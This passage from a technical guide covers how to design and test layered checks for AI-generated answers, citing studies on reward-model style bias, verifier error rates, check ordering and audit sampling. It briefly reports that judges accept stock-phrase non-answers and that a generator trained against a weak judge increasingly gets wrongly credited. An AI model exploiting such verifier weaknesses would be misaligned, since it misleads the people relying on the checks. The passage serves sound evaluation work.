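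Separate labels alone don't make the truth verdict more accurate. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) examined a reward model that scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores clearly separated good responses from bad only on safety questions. In mathematics and programming, the scores of right and wrong responses overlapped heavily. Ma and colleagues also gained little by having their model judge faithfulness before correctness.

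The truth verdict should also state exactly what the check established. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, studied models that translate planning problems, such as scheduling deliveries, into equations and solver code. Depending on the model, up to 31.1% of the outputs that reached the reference value still misrepresented the problem. For example, an output can omit a constraint that doesn't affect the result in the test case. When a check only compares values, the verdict should therefore be "the value matches the reference" rather than "the model of the problem is correct."

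### Use plausibility to route, rank and request rewrites

A check that uses little compute can determine which more compute-intensive check to run. In Li and colleagues' system, a controlling model selects which of four specialist checkers should examine each output. This took 53.6% fewer specialist calls than running all four every time. Running all four improved only some of the results, and only slightly. The controlling model reads the problem and the code, so the experiment supports routing in general more than routing by fluency.

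A weak check can also be more useful for weighting answers than for filtering them. *Checking the Checkers* describes a tool-based verifier whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Models trained on the result of a vote weighted by the verifier's verdicts beat models trained on a plain majority vote in all 15 comparisons. Using the same verdicts as a strict filter made the results worse.

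Ranking can also select wrong answers. Iyengar tested a system that submits the answer with the highest combined score from many verifiers. It was right 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. But on GPQA it was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge's verdict. A developer can limit this risk by ranking only answers that have passed the truth check.

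Asking a model to rewrite a clumsy answer carries a similar risk, because the model may change the content while improving the wording. The truth check therefore has to run on the rewritten version.

### Control what the truth check sees

The truth check should receive the question, the claim and the evidence, but not the generator's argument or any earlier verdict, since both can make a checker more lenient. The checker then has to do more of the work itself. The developer can't withhold the argument when it is what needs checking, as with a proof, and withholding it may not be worthwhile when the checker is too weak to assess the claim alone. In that case, the developer can record a verdict on the claim first and then show the argument to a separate checker.

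It is unclear whether the case for withholding information from reviewers applies to the user's request. *When Does a Second Model Help?* compared reviewers who saw the original requirements with reviewers who saw only the finished work. Without the requirements, the combined score for precision and recall rose by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fell by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. The study did not test whether these differences were due to chance. A truth check also needs the requirements when the claim being checked is that the work meets them.

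### Which check should run first?

If two layers can both reject an answer and neither sees the other's verdict, their order affects the cost but not which answers pass. In the running example, putting the coherence gate first reduces the number of candidates the truth check examines from 1,000 to 645. The gate therefore saves money if it costs less than 35.5% as much per candidate as the truth check. However, the gate also discards 25 correct but awkward answers, of which the new scorer would have accepted 22.5.

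Running the truth check first changes the output only if the plausibility check can no longer reject candidates. Suppose the new scorer examines all 1,000 candidates and the coherence check can then only send answers back for rewriting. If the rewrites leave the content unchanged, the pipeline keeps the 22.5 correct answers but also releases 33 wrong ones that the coherence check would otherwise have rejected. Precision is 90.0%, compared with 96.2% when the coherence check can reject answers.

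The choice therefore depends on how good the truth check is. If it is a proof checker or a thorough set of tests, few wrong answers remain for a coherence gate to catch, and a veto mostly discards correct but awkward answers. If the truth check still accepts a tenth of all errors, as here, a gate that rejects few correct answers is worth keeping. Even the harsh gate from the earlier example, which rejects 40% of correct answers, would now raise precision from 90.0% to 94.1%, although it lowered precision with the original scorer. A developer who replaces one layer should check whether the others still help.

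Another option is to check rejected answers a second time. *Checking the Checkers* reports an audit of 226,000 answers that automatic checkers had rejected during training, and 38.5% of them were correct. Having a small model recheck only the rejected answers improved the trained models' accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. Rechecking also gives wrong answers another chance to pass, and the study did not report how often the small model accepted them.

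These arguments about the order of the checks rest mainly on arithmetic. Published experiments that run the same two checks in both orders, with and without giving the first check a veto, would be better evidence.

### When another attempt makes false rejections harmless

False rejections do little harm when new attempts are easy to generate, the check doesn't reject the same kind of correct answer every time, and it accepts almost no wrong answers. Even so, allowing no false acceptances at all can cause many more false rejections. Balcan and colleagues prove that in some cases, tolerating one more false acceptance can prevent an arbitrarily large number of false rejections.

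A strict gate can make a system worse when there is no second attempt. Iyengar studied a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, using a language model as a verifier to estimate whether each patch was correct. When the agent had one attempt, submitting only patches that scored above 0.5 reduced the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because nothing replaced the correct patches that the verifier rejected. Iyengar's proposed method used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. However, his measure counts submitting nothing as a failure, so the gate might still be better for a project where a wrong patch does more harm than a missing one.

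Another attempt can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) analyses a system that replaces every flagged answer with a new attempt. If it flags N answers, a share π of them are wrong, retries repair a share R of the wrong ones and spoil a share D of the correct ones, then:

change in correct answers = N·(π·R − (1 − π)·D)

If 60 of 100 flagged answers are wrong, and retries fix 20% of the wrong answers but spoil 30% of the correct ones, the system gains 12 correct answers and loses 12. On 1,319 test questions, replacing every flagged answer produced a net gain of only eight correct answers. The best policy produced a net gain of 15, raising accuracy from 27.8% to 29.0%, which could be due to chance. Keeping the old answer until a new one passes a truth check avoids some of these losses.

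Answers that take many attempts deserve less trust, because they tend to come from questions that the generator seldom gets right, and a check's precision is lower on those questions. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-evaluated randomly chosen answers that a verifier had accepted, and the share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts a problem needed. Limiting attempts is a simple protection, provided that the pipeline can return no answer when it reaches the limit.

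### Allow "not established" as a result

Many checks can expose a false claim but cannot confirm a true one. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for economic theory, notes that a verifier that searches for flaws and finds none has only failed to refute the claim in the attempts it made. A numerical simulation that uses a single set of random numbers can also support a claim that other sets would contradict. A third verdict, "not established", covers these cases, along with missing sources, untested inputs and questions left unresolved when the allowed attempts run out.

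Whether to release an accepted answer depends on the odds that it is correct. Suppose returning "not established" neither helps nor harms anyone. With the original scorer, the odds that an accepted answer is correct are about 5 to 1, so releasing it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about five times as much harm as a right one does good. With the new scorer, that limit rises to about 25 times as much harm.

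The third verdict means fewer answers and more work for human reviewers. It doesn't help if users treat "not established" as a weak yes, or if someone has to act immediately either way. The experiments described earlier show that systems can be more accurate when they decline some questions, but not how people respond to such a verdict.

An empty list of faults also doesn't show that an output is correct. The detector built by Li and colleagues returned no findings for 85.3% of 484 correct outputs, compared with 48.3% for a simpler detector, so it raised far fewer false alarms. But it would also return no findings for a flawed output whose error it missed. A pipeline should therefore record "no fault found" and require other evidence, such as a test or a source, for approval.

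### A test set that crosses style with truth

To learn whether a check responds to truth or to polish, a developer needs four groups of answers. They can start with correct and wrong answers, rewrite each in a fluent and a clumsy style, and confirm that the rewriting did not change which answers are correct. If the scorers in the running example treat awkward and well-written correct answers alike, their accept rates would be:

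| Test answers | Original scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent and correct | 90% | 90% |
| Clumsy and correct | 90% | 90% |
| Fluent and wrong | 60% | 10% |
| Clumsy and wrong | 10% | 10% |

A test that used only clumsy errors would show no difference between the two scorers. Small samples also give imprecise acceptance rates. If a check accepts 10 of 100 fluent wrong answers, its true acceptance rate for such answers could easily be anywhere from 5% to 18%. Accepting none of 300 shows only that the rate is probably below 1%.

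*RM-Bench* is the closest published example. Liu and colleagues collected correct and wrong responses, mostly from GPT-4o, and prepared each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. They then tested whether reward models scored the correct response above the wrong one in all nine style combinations. The best model overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1%, which hides a large effect of style. It scored the correct response higher 89.0% of the time when that response had the more favourable style, but only 46.6% of the time when the wrong response did (28.4% for mathematics).

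Those reward models date from 2024, but the benchmark is still in use. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), for example, uses it in work on reducing bias in reward models. However, the benchmark covers length and formatting rather than clumsy writing, and a concise answer isn't necessarily clumsy. It also measures which of two responses a model prefers, so it doesn't provide the accept rates that a gate's developer needs.

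The test should include clumsy wrong answers, even though a judge ought to reject them easily. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when the response was only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, Llama-3-70B as a judge wrongly accepted it 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o.

### Use the generator's own errors

The wrong answers should come from the generator that the pipeline will use, because artificial errors can make a verifier look better than it is. Li and colleagues built a careful test set with both kinds of error. Besides their 484 correct outputs, they made 1,266 outputs with one inserted error each and had experts label 6,292 outputs from 13 models. Developers know exactly what a detector should find in the outputs with inserted errors, and they can see from the natural outputs which errors occur in practice. Mistakes in the objective, the quantity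 to maximise or minimise, account for 18 of the study's 83 types of error but only about 4% of the error labels on natural outputs, so a test with equal numbers of each type would give them far too much weight.

Even artificial errors that closely resemble natural ones may not fully replace them. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) inserted mistakes into multiplication problems, and these covered nearly all the kinds of mistake the models made themselves. Training on them did not teach the models to correct their own work. This result concerns training, so it is only a reason for caution about using artificial errors in tests.

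### Measure how often the layers fail together

The test set can then show whether two layers share a weakness:

1. Run both layers on every answer, including those that the first would normally stop.
2. Record each layer's false-accept rate and the share of wrong answers that both accept.
3. Record the second layer's false-accept rate on survivors alone.
4. Divide the joint false-accept rate by the product of the two separate rates.

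joint-failure ratio = joint FAR / (FAR₁ × FAR₂)

In the running example, the gate accepts 34% of wrong answers, the original scorer accepts 25%, and both accept 16.9%. The ratio is 0.169 / (0.34 × 0.25), or about 2, so twice as many errors get through as would if the layers erred independently. With the new scorer, the ratio is 0.034 / (0.34 × 0.10), or 1. A ratio below 1 would mean that each layer tends to catch what the other misses.

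The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. The joint rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two separate rates, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger one. Two layers that each accept 80% of errors have a ratio of at most 1.25, even if they always fail together. Developers should also report the joint rate, which determines how many wrong answers the pipeline releases.

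Published results sometimes contain enough information to calculate the ratio. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Claude missed 94 of the 150 planted errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54, so the ratio is 1.2, and the highest it could have been is 1.6. This estimate is rough because the study matched findings to errors automatically and could not confirm that all its records of Claude's reviews were unedited.

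Other studies measure overlap in ways that are harder to use. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as verifiers. Their sets of errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. These figures include false rejections, but the relevant measure for a series of gates is the overlap between false acceptances. GPT-5.4 was often too strict on the programming tasks, which may have lowered the overlap there, because a strict checker mostly makes false rejections and a lenient one mostly makes false acceptances.

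### Audit samples and retest after changes

Once the pipeline is running, people should check random samples of both accepted and rejected answers. They can use the accepted answers to estimate precision and the rejected ones to find correct answers that the pipeline discards. These audits take up skilled reviewers' time and give only approximate results. If the true precision is 83.5%, a sample of 100 accepted answers will usually give an estimate between 76% and 91%.

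The auditor needs better evidence than the layers had. Compared with human experts, language-model judges in *Mining or Synthesis?* underestimated how many wrong answers the verifier had accepted. Reliability also fell as the number of attempts rose, so the audit should report answers that took many attempts separately.

Even unchanged checks need a new test when the generator changes. Iyengar applied the original HumanEval tests to programs from 17 models and used a more thorough set of tests to decide which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues saw the same trend with language-model verifiers.

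Setting a separate threshold for each generator may solve part of this problem. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. When Iyengar set each generator's threshold so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 did. The larger model's answers had received higher scores whether they were right or wrong, so a higher threshold for that model removed the difference. This fix doesn't work for a test suite that only passes or fails a program, because there is no threshold to adjust.

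A generator also changes when it trains against a verifier. *Checking the Checkers* describes training with a weak medical judge that graded answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria the judge newly counted as met, the share it counted wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. The survey therefore recommends measuring both kinds of error on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

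A small labelled trial can guide many of these choices. Iyengar's method typically uses 32 labelled answers to each question to choose the generators, the number of attempts and the amount of checking. On questions outside the trial, some version of the method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available choice in every setting. Every fixed rule he tested, such as always using the strongest generator, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The trial has to capture how questions differ. When the method assumed that judges were equally reliable on every GPQA question, it predicted a gain of 10.0 points from extra verdicts, but the actual gain was 4.8. The trial and test questions also came from the same benchmarks, so a developer whose users start asking different questions would need a new trial.
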